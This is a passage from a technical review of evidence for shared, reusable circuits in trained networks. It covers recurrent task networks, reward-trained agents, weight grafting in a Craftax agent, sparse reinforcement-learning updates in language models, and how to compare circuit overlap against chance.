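One pair of tasks falls between these cases. Both required the network to compare two stimuli and respond towards the stronger one, while each task used a different input channel for its stimuli. Separate clusters handled the two channels, but both tasks used the same ring attractor for memory. The key-fetcher could have a similar layout, with separate detectors for red and blue keys feeding one path-finder.

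### Learning a new task from old motifs

If motifs are reusable, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on various sets of tasks, then froze every weight except those leading out of a new cue and had the networks learn the "memory-anti" task.

Networks that had already learned the other 14 tasks learned "memory-anti" about as fast as networks that had learned only two, a delayed "anti" task and an ordinary memory task. Together, these two tasks contain the motifs that "memory-anti" requires. Networks that had learned a memory task but no "anti" task were slower and less consistent, and those with no earlier training were slow or failed to learn it. Each group had five networks.

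This is good evidence of reuse, because the recurrent weights couldn't change. But a new cue can do more than select an existing motif. The slower networks developed a new "anti" motif through changes to the cue's weights alone, while still reusing the old motif for memory. Learning speed is therefore a clue to reuse, but confirming it requires examining the fixed points.

Networks learned two tasks less well with this approach than by training every weight from scratch. Both tasks required checking whether stimuli matched, and both had unusual motifs. A third task with an unusual motif was easy to learn either way.

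In the 2019 study, the cues could be combined. The network performed a delayed "anti" task when it received "anti" plus "delayed go" minus "go" in place of the task's usual cue. It had already learned the task with that usual cue, so the result shows that the cues have a useful structure but doesn't show that the network could perform an entirely new task. The same substitution failed for a task that involved matching stimuli.

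Some researchers build reusable parts in from the start. In *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) used one network to choose which of several small recurrent networks should run at each step. The system could solve a new sequence of familiar operations from a single example without changing any weights. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025) switched between sets of recurrent weights according to the inferred stage of a task, and found that learning one task could help with both later and earlier ones. As with other work on built-in modules, these results show that reuse is helpful but provide little evidence about networks without them.

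### Networks trained on reward

All the recurrent networks above learned by reducing the error between their output and the correct output, not from reward. Networks trained on reward may not develop the same clusters or motifs.

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) provide the most direct test in reward-trained networks, in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*. They used PPO to train 20 recurrent networks, each on five tasks that involved choosing the most valuable offer. The standard task offered different quantities of two goods. The others added uncertain rewards, bundles of goods, a third option, or a delay between the offers. The actor and critic read from the same 256 recurrent units.

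Clustering the units by variance revealed a group active in all five tasks, as well as specialised groups for the three-option task and the task with a delay. The researchers then disabled each group in one representative network. Disabling a specialised group mainly impaired its own task, while disabling the shared group severely impaired all five. This test supports the idea that the network reuses units across tasks.

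But these tasks make sharing almost unavoidable. The value of an offer is

$$\text{value}=\rho\times q\times p$$

where $\rho$ is the worth of one unit of the good, $q$ is the quantity and $p$ is the probability of receiving it. The standard task is simply the uncertain task with $p=1$. Networks trained only on the three-option task could immediately do both of these simpler tasks, and the cue was largely redundant for four of the five. By contrast, "memory" and "memory-anti" require opposite responses to the same dot, so a network has to combine a shared part with something that differs.

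Networks also learned the three harder tasks in fewer trials if they already knew the standard task, and in fewer still if they had also learned the uncertain one. Some of this gain may have little to do with choosing between offers, because networks starting from scratch first had to learn to wait for the response period. The extra benefit of the second task suggests that the networks also reused something they had learned about value. Unlike Driscoll and colleagues, Battista and colleagues let all the weights change, so faster learning doesn't show that the old circuit survived.

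Their results also suggest that a preference might be stored in the network's input weights. In another 50 networks, they varied how much one good was worth during training. The average weight on the input for that good's quantity closely tracked the preference the network learned ($R^2=0.84$). If this applies more widely, changing what an agent prefers might require changing its input weights rather than the circuit that compares options. The evidence would be stronger if editing those weights in a trained network changed its choices as predicted.

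*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with supervised learning on the same decision tasks. In the main task, a cue indicated which of two noisy signals the network had to judge. Supervised networks almost always settled at a fixed point when the signals continued for a long time. PPO-trained networks were more likely to keep oscillating, especially when the signals were ambiguous or the initial weights covered a wider range. They also devoted similar numbers of units to evidence for each choice, while supervised networks divided their units less evenly.

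This study examines structure within one kind of task. The two cues could count as two tasks, but the researchers didn't disable any units to test whether both tasks relied on the same ones. The oscillations suggest that searching only for fixed points could miss part of how a reward-trained network works. However, they appeared when the researchers extended the stimulus well beyond its normal length, and nobody has tested whether the network needs them in an ordinary trial.

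The difference between training methods may also depend on the measure used. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that learning several tasks produced abstract representations under both supervised and reinforcement learning, though the networks were not recurrent.

Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose units communicate in brief pulses, or spikes. They divided the units in advance into a controller, a module for each action and, in some agents, extra "latent" modules. They trained each agent on only one task, either balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum or landing a spacecraft, so the study can't show reuse across tasks.

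How a module is disabled can change the result. In one group of pole-balancing agents, cutting the latent modules' outgoing connections changed the median return by only +2, but disconnecting the modules entirely lowered it by 112. The latent modules had been absorbing some of the controller's signal, and without them, all of it went to the action modules. The agents' performance depended on this division of the signal, not on the latent modules' output. Similarly, disabling the shared group in the economic-choice network might ruin performance on all five tasks by upsetting the balance of activity, even if the group does a different job in each.

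## Comparing the weights that change when the reward changes

The methods so far look for shared parts in a network that has finished training. A researcher can also give the trained agent a new reward, train it a little longer and see which weights change. If the agent can learn to hunt cows by changing a few weights, and to gather coal by changing a few others, those weights might store its goals. But changing other weights could sometimes have produced the same behaviour, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

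### How weight grafting works

The researcher makes several copies of one trained agent and fine-tunes each copy on a different reward, with a penalty for moving weights away from their original values:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\sum_i |w_i - w_i^0|$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the usual training loss for the new reward, $w_i^0$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then ranks the weights by how far they moved, copies the top fraction into the original agent, and measures its return under the new reward.

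The copying step is called *weight grafting*. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced it with the formula

$$\bar\theta(\gamma)=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, $\gamma$ is a mask, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They wanted a mask with very few ones that still kept the fine-tuned model's performance. For example, grafting the top half of these four weights changes only A and B:

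| Weight | Original | Fine-tuned | Change | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.10 | +0.60 | 1.10 |
| B | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. If the input to weight A is usually 0.1 and the input to weight C is usually 5, the change to A adds 0.06 to the next unit and the change to C adds 0.1. This graft would leave out the change to C, even though it has the larger effect.

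The penalty also affects how concentrated the changes are. Suppose a unit computes $2w_1+w_2$ and its output needs to rise by 1. Raising $w_1$ by 0.5 and leaving $w_2$ alone minimizes the penalty above. With a penalty on squared changes, the best solution would instead raise $w_1$ by 0.4 and $w_2$ by 0.2. A small graft that works therefore shows that a small set of changes is enough, but training may have found such a small set because of the penalty.

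Finally, the method detects only weights that differ between the original agent and its copies. A path-finder that works equally well for every reward needs no adjustment, so its weights may not appear in any of the changed sets. If two sets overlap, both rewards led to changes in some of the same weights, but this doesn't show that the two tasks use the same circuit.

### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

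The most direct use of this method on a reinforcement learning agent is the 2025 study *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, which its author also published as *Searching for Goals*. Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI system's search process inspired the study. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where it had to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools. It earned rewards for increasingly complex achievements.

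The author chose Craftax because it seemed likely to encourage reasoning that could serve many goals. The game has no single end point, and many tasks have prerequisites, such as gathering wood to build the crafting table needed for a pickaxe. Different tasks also require the same fighting, survival and navigation skills. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters. It took a buffer of past observations as input and trained with PPO for 1 billion steps.

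The author first looked for goals in the agent's activity by using linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. The agent's view and inventory often make it obvious what it will do next. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals.

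The author concluded that the agent's activity contains no more information about goals than its observations do, and that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. In the key-fetcher, a probe on the raw input could predict the target perfectly because the input includes the task cue, but the network might still represent the goal. The failure to steer the agent is more relevant, though a probe can find a direction that predicts the next item without finding the direction that later layers use. These results mainly show that the probes couldn't find a goal representation, which is weak evidence that there isn't one.

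### Grafting new behaviour into the agent

The author then fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps each on 12 different rewards:

| Type of reward | Targets |
|---|---|
| Hunting | Cows, snails, zombies, skeletons |
| Crafting | Torches, arrows |
| Gathering | Coal, iron, stone, wood |
| Placing stone | On water, on lava |

Some of these tasks take several steps. The agent needs a stone pickaxe to gather coal or iron, and it has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table to make a torch.

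Grafting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned agent on the new reward. The comparison used 1,000 episodes per reward. The result is impressive because the grafted weights have to work alongside millions of weights that weren't fine-tuned. But the returns cover only the new reward, so they don't show how well the agent kept its other abilities.

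The 0.5% of weights that changed most for each reward (25,000 weights) overlapped substantially between related goals, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which both require exploration, survival and combat. This suggests that which weights change depends at least partly on the task. If the same weights changed whatever the reward, we would not expect related goals to overlap more than unrelated ones.

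The author also fine-tuned the agent on each reward with five environment seeds. Many of the weights that changed most were the same in all five runs, while five random sets of this size would share almost none. The author took this as evidence that the weights correspond to the rewards. But all five runs started from the same agent, and some of its weights may change easily under any reward. Testing this requires comparing the overlap between seeds with the overlap between rewards, using the same number of runs for both. The study's figures don't allow this comparison directly, because they count weights shared by five runs for seeds but by only two for rewards.

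In the last test, the author grafted the changes for two rewards into the agent at once, averaging any weights that were in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both goals, which is good evidence that the two sets of changes don't interfere much. Overlap alone couldn't show this. If one reward had raised a shared weight by 0.3 and the other had lowered it by 0.3, the weight would still count as overlap, but averaging would cancel both changes.

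### Why the author concluded that the agent has reflexes

The author attributes the new behaviour to reflexes rather than to long-range reasoning that can be redirected towards a new goal. Fine-tuning on coal might just strengthen habits that already led the agent to gather coal. The author compares these habits to "shards", learned tendencies that activate under certain conditions.

The main reason is that each set of weights was tied to a particular goal. The author had no common set in which to write an arbitrary target, and each new behaviour first required 50 million steps of training on its own reward. Also, ten of the 12 rewards were for things that already earned the agent a reward the first time it did them in a normal episode. The other two, placing stone on water and on lava, were useful for getting around. The study therefore shows that a researcher can make the agent favour things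 it had already learned to do, but not that a researcher can set its goal freely.

The grafting results don't rule out planning, though. An agent could have a general planner and a stored value for each outcome, such as 1 for a cow and 1 for a piece of coal. Fine-tuning it to hunt cows might raise the first value to 10 and leave the planner unchanged. The changed weights would again be few, specific to cows and easy to combine with the weights for another goal. The author accepts that the weights might evaluate actions with respect to different goals, and calls the results on this point inconclusive. The case for reflexes rests mostly on the failed search for a goal in the agent's activity.

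The author also suggests that agents based on language models might be easier to retarget, because their training text could have taught them about almost any goal we would want to give them. The Craftax experiments don't test this, but researchers have looked closely at which weights change when language models are trained by reinforcement learning.

### Small changed sets in language models

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, across ten models and seven algorithms, including some that learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights changed, even though nothing in the training explicitly encouraged this. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed 85% to 94%. The changes from reinforcement learning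 were spread fairly evenly across the layers, except that the normalisation layers barely changed.

They then checked whether different training runs changed the same weights. The table gives the percentage of the smaller changed set that also belonged to the larger one:

| What differed between the runs | Observed overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 67.1% | 36.7% |
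| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the original model contains a partly transferable subnetwork. The first two rows are the most interesting for comparing tasks. One dataset consisted of general preferences and the other of answers to maths problems, yet the overlap was no lower than between two runs on the same data. The maths run changed fewer weights, which would raise its overlap if they were the ones that change most easily. But the comparison gives little reason to think that which weights change reveals what the model learned.

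In another experiment, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the fully trained ones or slightly better, with average scores of 41.9 against 40.3 on one set of tests and 72.2 against 69.8 on another. Between 90% and 94% of their weights matched those of the fully trained models, and all of them were within 0.0001.

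These matches are less striking than they seem. The researchers froze the weights that had not changed the first time, so those match almost automatically. If they made up 80% of the network, a 94% match overall would mean that about 70% of the *trained* weights matched. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, so a weight would typically need around 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. Two models' weights could easily agree to within that margin because neither set had moved far from the starting point.

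### How much of this is rounding?

Language models commonly store their weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. The gaps between the numbers BF16 can represent grow with the size of those numbers, so a change to a weight $w$ is lost in rounding if it is smaller than roughly $|w|/256$ (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*).

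For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. The common optimiser Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. A typical learning rate is $3\times10^{-6}$, so one step is far too small to change the 16-bit value. If the training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, the steps can add up, and the 16-bit value will change after about 26 steps in the same direction. If it has only the 16-bit weights, each step is rounded away and the weight may never change. A smaller weight, such as 0.0005, can change in a single step.

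Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same. Mukherjee and colleagues had attributed the small number of changed weights mainly to the training data, reasoning that a model should need to change less when it learns from answers close to those it already gives. Their evidence included a model in which 91% of weights stayed the same after supervised training on its own correct answers. But some of their comparisons used released models whose training settings may have differed, and Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main influence on how many weights change.

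The figure of 5% to 30% also depends on how researchers decide whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a threshold of 0.00000001, the proportion of changed weights rose from 19% to 48% in one model and from 4% to 28% in another. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold that scales with the size of the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored 16-bit values are identical. In the models it covered, reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights.

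Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the effect but can't explain it alone. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, as expected if rounding had caused it. But runs with different data and algorithms still tended to change the same weights. In one block of a model, 55% to 60% of the weights changed in at least one of two runs were changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The researchers attribute this overlap to the structure of the original model, which steers training towards some weights and away from others.

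Part of this agreement could still come from rounding. Small weights are more likely than large ones to show a change after rounding, and runs that start from the same model have the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed sets contained more small weights than expected by chance. A fairer baseline would draw random sets with the same mix of weight sizes as the changed sets.

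Zhu and colleagues also transformed the weights of some layers without changing the model's outputs. They rotated the matrices in one layer, and both rotated the matrices and shuffled the attention heads in another. After training, the overlap between the changed weights and those from an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They see this as evidence that the model's structure causes the pattern. Weight size could also play a role, because rotating a matrix changes which of its entries are small. Two models that compute the same function can therefore change in different places when they learn, so the positions of the changed weights partly depend on how the weights represent the function.

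### When rounding moves the skill

Rounding can reverse the result of a grafting experiment. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction. The policies learned first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on all 50 Meta-World tasks together. With the default settings, 91% to 97% of the weights in the attention and feedforward layers did not change at all, because the software stored them in 16 bits and updated them in place. The layers that adjust the network to each stage of generating an action used 32 bits.

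The researchers grafted each group of layers into the policy from before reinforcement learning. They then repeated the experiment with 32-bit copies of the attention and feedforward weights:

| Policy | Success with default rounding | Success with 32-bit copies |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| Graft of the stage-adjusting layers only | 71.1% | 49.6% |
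| Graft of the attention and feedforward layers only | 57.4% | 67.9% |

Under the default settings, the stage-adjusting layers seemed to contain everything the policy had learned. With 32-bit copies, they contained none of it, and the other layers accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement. A graft can therefore identify where one training run stored a skill without showing that the location is special. Here, training changed the layers that rounding still allowed to change.

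### Random weights also work

If the changed weights were uniquely suited to the task, training other weights should work badly. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this by training a random 1% of a model's weights and freezing the rest. They used language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and rewarded them for solving maths problems correctly or for sorting names alphabetically.

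They tried 20 random sets on each of several tests, and training nearly any of them worked at least as well as training the whole model. Any two sets shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights. The title refers to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork (a "winning ticket") that could match it if trained alone. These experiments suggest that a pretrained language model has a huge number of winning tickets.

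Performance held up with as few as 0.05% of the weights, then fell sharply at around 0.01%. The choice of weights still mattered somewhat, since training only the first or last layer worked less well than training a random set of the same size. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that a model learned more slowly when they trained only its "principal" weights, which dominate a simplified version of each weight matrix, than when they trained the others. But they used a low learning rate, and if principal weights tend to be large, rounding may have hidden more of the updates to them.

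Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by arguing that each training step changes the model's behaviour only slightly, and that only a few directions of change matter. If each direction involves many weights, a random set of weights will include enough of them to move the model in any of those directions. They estimate that about 44 directions mattered in the smaller model.

The general idea is plausible, but the estimated number of directions is doubtful. It came from 150 recorded gradients, so the method couldn't have found more than 150. The theory also predicts that training will succeed once there are moderately more trainable weights than directions, but the smaller model began to fail with about 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions. Something else must limit training with so few weights. Adewuyi and colleagues found that training collapsed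 more often with random sets, which may partly explain the failure. They also tested only fairly small models, for 100 to 150 training steps.

The robot policies provide similar evidence from a network that learned many tasks. Guo and colleagues froze the original network and trained a small add-on with 0.4% as many parameters as full training would update. Average success on the 50 tasks late in training was 70.6% with the add-on and 70.5% with full training, but the weight changes from the two methods bore almost no resemblance to each other.

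### How both findings can be true

Training can repeatedly change the same weights even if almost any others would do. A single unit can show how. Suppose it adds up 100 inputs, each equal to 1 and multiplied by its own weight, and its output needs to rise by 0.1. Raising any ten weights by 0.01 each would work, so changing two completely different sets of weights could produce the same output.

Now suppose that half of the weights are about 0.01, the other half are about 1, and training can adjust all of them. With 16-bit rounding, a change of 0.002 shows up in the small weights but is rounded away in the large ones. Training can therefore produce the whole increase by raising the 50 small weights by 0.002 each. Every run would appear to change the same 50 weights, although the large ones could have produced the same increase if training had frozen the small ones and taken bigger steps.

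The learning rates are consistent with this. Adewuyi and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher when they trained 1% of the weights than when they trained all of them, and 1,000 times higher when they trained 0.1%. When fewer weights are trained, each one has to change more.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured which weights training tends to change, while Adewuyi and colleagues measured which ones it could change. The changed subnetwork works when trained alone, but this is much less informative because a random one does too. Two tasks whose changed weights don't overlap could still depend on the same computation, because even two runs on a single task can succeed by changing almost entirely different weights.

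This weakens the case that the Craftax agent keeps each goal in its own small set of weights, but doesn't refute it. A 5-million-parameter agent probably has much less spare capacity than a pretrained language model, so random sets of weights might not work in it. The simplest test would be to freeze the 25,000 weights that changed most for hunting cows, then fine-tune the agent to hunt cows again. If it learned just as well, those weights would be convenient for learning the behaviour but not necessary. If it failed even with a higher learning rate and several random seeds, while freezing the 25,000 weights that changed most for an unrelated reward did no harm, the case for calling them the agent's cow-hunting weights would be much stronger.

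## Measuring overlap and comparing it with chance

Masks, recordings and fine-tuning each give the researcher a set of parts for each task, and the researcher can then count the parts that the sets share. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect if the tasks had nothing special in common. For example, two masks that each keep 90% of a network must share at least 80% of it, whatever the tasks are. Researchers usually estimate the expected overlap from random sets, but these estimates are generally too low.

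### Three measures

Suppose the red mask keeps 100 of the key-fetcher's weights, the blue mask keeps 200, and 50 weights are in both. Call the sets $A$ and $B$, and let vertical bars count their members. Two common measures are

$$\text{one-sided overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}=\frac{50}{100}=0.5,\qquad \text{Jaccard similarity}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{50}{250}=0.2$$

The one-sided overlap depends on which set's size you divide by. Half of the red set is in the blue set, but only a quarter of the blue set is in the red set. The *Jaccard similarity* is the same in both directions because it divides the number of shared weights by the number of weights in at least one of the two sets. For three or more tasks, researchers often report the *share common to all tasks*, which is the number of weights that appear in every mask divided by the number that appear in at least one.

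Each measure can mislead. One-sided overlap reaches 100% whenever $B$ is the whole network. Jaccard similarity can't exceed 0.5 if one set is twice the size of the other, even if the larger set contains the smaller. The share common to all tasks can't rise as researchers add tasks, so the share from a study of four tasks isn't comparable with the share from a study of ten.

### What random sets would share

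Suppose $A$ contains a fraction $p$ of the network's $N$ weights and $B$ contains a fraction $q$, both chosen at random. Each weight has a chance $pq$ of being in both sets, so they share about $pqN$ weights. Dividing by the size of $A$ gives a one-sided overlap of $q$. The other two measures, with $k$ masks of equal size in the last formula, come to

$$J=\frac{pq}{p+q-pq},\qquad \text{share common to all}=\frac{p^k}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

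For two sets of the same size, $J$ simplifies to $p/(2-p)$. Two random 1% subsets therefore have a Jaccard similarity of $0.01/1.99$, or about 0.005. Adewuyi and colleagues measured almost exactly this value between their random masks, nearly all of which trained as well as the full model.

The Craftax agent had about 5 million weights, and *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* grafted between 500 and 50,000 of them at a time. Two random sets of 25,000 weights would share about 125 on average, because each weight in one set has a 0.5% chance of being in the other. The standard deviation is about 11, so an overlap of 160 weights would be clearly above chance, even though it would make up only 0.64% of each set.

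An overlap can be far above chance and still be tiny. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* found grafting regions of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model. When one model had learned several tasks, their regions were almost disjoint. But two random regions of this size would share about one weight, so regions that shared 50 would overlap far more than chance predicts and still look almost disjoint. The overlap tended to be larger for tasks that seemed more alike, which is more informative than its small size.

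For larger sets, the ratio to chance is useful but has a ceiling. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two training runs that each changed 36.7% of a language model's weights. Of the weights that one run changed, 60.5% also changed in the other, which is 1.65 times the chance level. The ratio could not have exceeded $1/0.367$, or 2.7, whereas for 1% subsets it could reach 100. An alternative is to rescale the overlap so that chance is 0 and complete overlap is 1:

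$$\frac{0.605-0.367}{1-0.367}\approx 0.38$$

The same calculation can be applied to the MiniGrid results of Liu and colleagues, who reported that pruning removed 12.82% of the weights. If that figure applies to each of the four masks, each kept 87.18%. Four independent random masks of that size would share $0.8718^4$, or about 58%, of the weights that any of them used, compared with the 96.84% observed. The 12.82% could instead be the share of weights that were in no mask at all. This would make little difference, because each mask would still have kept at least 84% of the network, and the chance level would be between 51% and 58%.

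In HoloOcean, the observed share was 98.23%, while four random masks that each kept two-thirds of the weights would share only about 20%. Overlap above chance is evidently not enough to show shared knowledge. By that standard, the evidence would be much stronger in HoloOcean than in MiniGrid, but the HoloOcean agent is the one that performed about equally badly on every task.

### Why random sets are too easy to beat

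A random set is equally likely to include any weight, but some weights would be in almost any circuit. Large weights tend to affect the output more than small ones, early layers carry the input to the rest of the network, and some units are active on every task.

The overlap expected by chance can depend heavily on how the circuits' weights are split between layers. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights in its first layer and 9,000 in later layers. The red and blue circuits each contain 1,000 weights, of which 800 are in the first layer. Two random sets of 1,000 weights would share about 100, or 10%. Random sets with the same split between layers as the circuits would share about $800\times800/1{,}000=640$ weights in the first layer and 4 in the rest, or 64%. A researcher who found 64% overlap and compared it with 10% would report a lot of reuse, even though the split between layers is enough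 to explain the overlap.

Masks can also overlap because they discard the same weights. Liu and colleagues noticed that pruning had removed much of several rows and columns of the weight matrices, which suggests that some units did little for any task. If these units account for 12 of the 12.82 percentage points of weights removed in MiniGrid, each mask would keep 87.18 of the other 88 points, or 99.1%. Four random masks drawn from those remaining weights would share about 96% of them, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The true figure may be much lower than 12 points, but checking it would be easy and could change the conclusion.

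A shared starting point has a similar effect. In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained image networks several times from the same initial weights and pruned each one to a small subnetwork. When they also fixed some of the randomness in training, the subnetworks overlapped more than expected by chance, even if one network had learned to recognise handwritten digits and the other to recognise clothing. In one layer, the overlap was 7.5% to 15%, against about 5% expected by chance. The same may be true of copies of one agent fine-tuned on different rewards.

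### Similar masks that didn't transfer

An older result from language models shows that a high overlap can be very misleading. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model trained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it on a task, removed the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the others to the values they had before fine-tuning, and repeated this until the network was small enough.

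The masks for ten language tasks were more than 90% alike, measured as the Jaccard similarity of the weights they removed. If each mask removed 70% of the weights, as in the main experiments, random masks would score 54%. The researchers then trained the weights left by one task's mask on another task. They counted the mask as transferring if it worked at least as well as the mask found on the second task. Of 11 source tasks, including the original word-filling task, only three produced masks that transferred to more than two other tasks.

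This is a strict standard. When the researchers allowed a drop of 2.5 percentage points, the masks from seven source tasks transferred to at least half of the other tasks. Similarity predicted transfer poorly. The mask for the word-filling task was the least similar to the rest, yet it transferred to every task.

The masks were probably so similar because fine-tuning changes BERT's weights only slightly. The weights that were smallest before fine-tuning are mostly still the smallest afterwards, so pruning by size removes nearly the same ones for every task. A mask made by removing the smallest weights before any fine-tuning is therefore a better comparison than a random mask. Chen and colleagues made one, and it transferred about as well as the best mask from the ten language tasks. Even so, with 70% of weights removed, two masks that are 90% alike each keep about 4 million weights that the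 other removes.

The score also depends on whether the researcher counts the weights the masks remove or the weights they keep. The same two masks would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.90 for removed weights and 0.78 for kept weights, compared with chance levels of 0.54 and 0.18.

### Stronger comparisons

The simplest improvement is to match the random sets to the circuits. The researcher groups the network's weights by layer and size, counts how many weights each circuit takes from each group, and draws random sets with the same counts. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often matching alone produces an overlap as large as the observed one. For circuits made of units, the researcher can match on average activity instead of weight size. Matching can also hide real sharing. If a shared path-finder consists of all the large weights in one layer, every random set matched on layer and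 size will contain it too.

*Repeating the extraction for the same task* shows how high the overlap between tasks could realistically be. If two red masks made with different random choices have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.6, we can't expect red and blue masks to be more similar than that. This limit can be as low as chance. When Grosse and Backes didn't fix the randomness in training, subnetworks trained on the same images from the same initial weights overlapped about as much as random ones. With such a method, low overlap between two tasks wouldn't show whether they share a mechanism.

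The opposite problem appears in the language models Mukherjee and colleagues studied, where runs on different data overlapped at least as much as runs with different seeds. On the rescaled measure, runs on different data scored 0.48 (with overlap taken as a share of the weights changed by the run that changed fewer), and runs with different seeds scored 0.38.

An *unrelated task* gives a more realistic floor than random sets do. The key-fetcher might also learn to pace back and forth along one wall. Pacing uses the same inputs and the same four moves as fetching a key, but it doesn't require a path to a target. These invented figures show how the comparisons work together:

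| Sets compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Two masks for fetching the red key | 0.80 |
| Red key and blue key | 0.72 |
| Red key and pacing | 0.68 |
| Random sets matched for layer and weight size | 0.60 |
| Purely random sets | 0.45 |

The overlap between the two keys, 0.72, is far above the level expected for random sets. But it is only a third of the way from the overlap with the unrelated task (0.68) to the overlap between repeated extractions (0.80), since $(0.72-0.68)/(0.80-0.68)=0.33$. Most of the overlap would come from weights that any task on this grid needs.

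The researcher should then repeat the whole comparison in agents trained from other seeds, checking within each agent whether the red and blue masks overlap more than the red and pacing masks. If they do in nine agents out of ten, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Comparing masks weight by weight between agents doesn't work, because a weight in one agent has no natural counterpart in another that started from different random values. Grosse and Backes found only chance-level overlap between such networks.

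### Consistency and specificity

A task's circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that the same parts recur across different examples of the task, and *specific*, meaning that it differs from the circuits for other tasks. Repeated extraction tests the first property, and comparison with unrelated tasks tests the second. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that ranged from adding two-digit numbers to answering science questions.

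They looked for circuits made of two kinds of parts. The larger parts were attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's information separately. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 of these. The smaller parts were the neurons inside the MLP blocks, and each model had at least 229,376 neurons.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each part affected the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit $S$ consisted of the parts that they kept for at least half of the examples. If $C_i$ is the set for example $i$, then

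$$\text{consistency}=\text{average of }\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

This is a one-sided overlap. To measure specificity, they disabled circuits and recorded the damage. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after disabling task $B$'s circuit. The *specificity gap* is

$$\Delta_A^A-\text{average of }\Delta_A^B\text{ over the other tasks}$$

If disabling the key-fetcher's red circuit reduced its success with red keys by 60 points, and disabling its blue circuit reduced it by 55, the gap would be 5 points. The results for the language models depended heavily on the size of the parts:

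| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap (average) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific, since disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific but barely consistent. Li and Subramani found the same contrast with a second method for estimating which parts matter.

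The circuits' lack of specificity is consistent with their overlap between tasks. Circuits made of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 across pairs of tasks, including pairs as different as addition and science questions. In one model, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies had interpreted shared parts as evidence of a shared algorithm, including one in which two language tasks shared 78% of their attention heads. But parts that every task needs would produce the same overlap.

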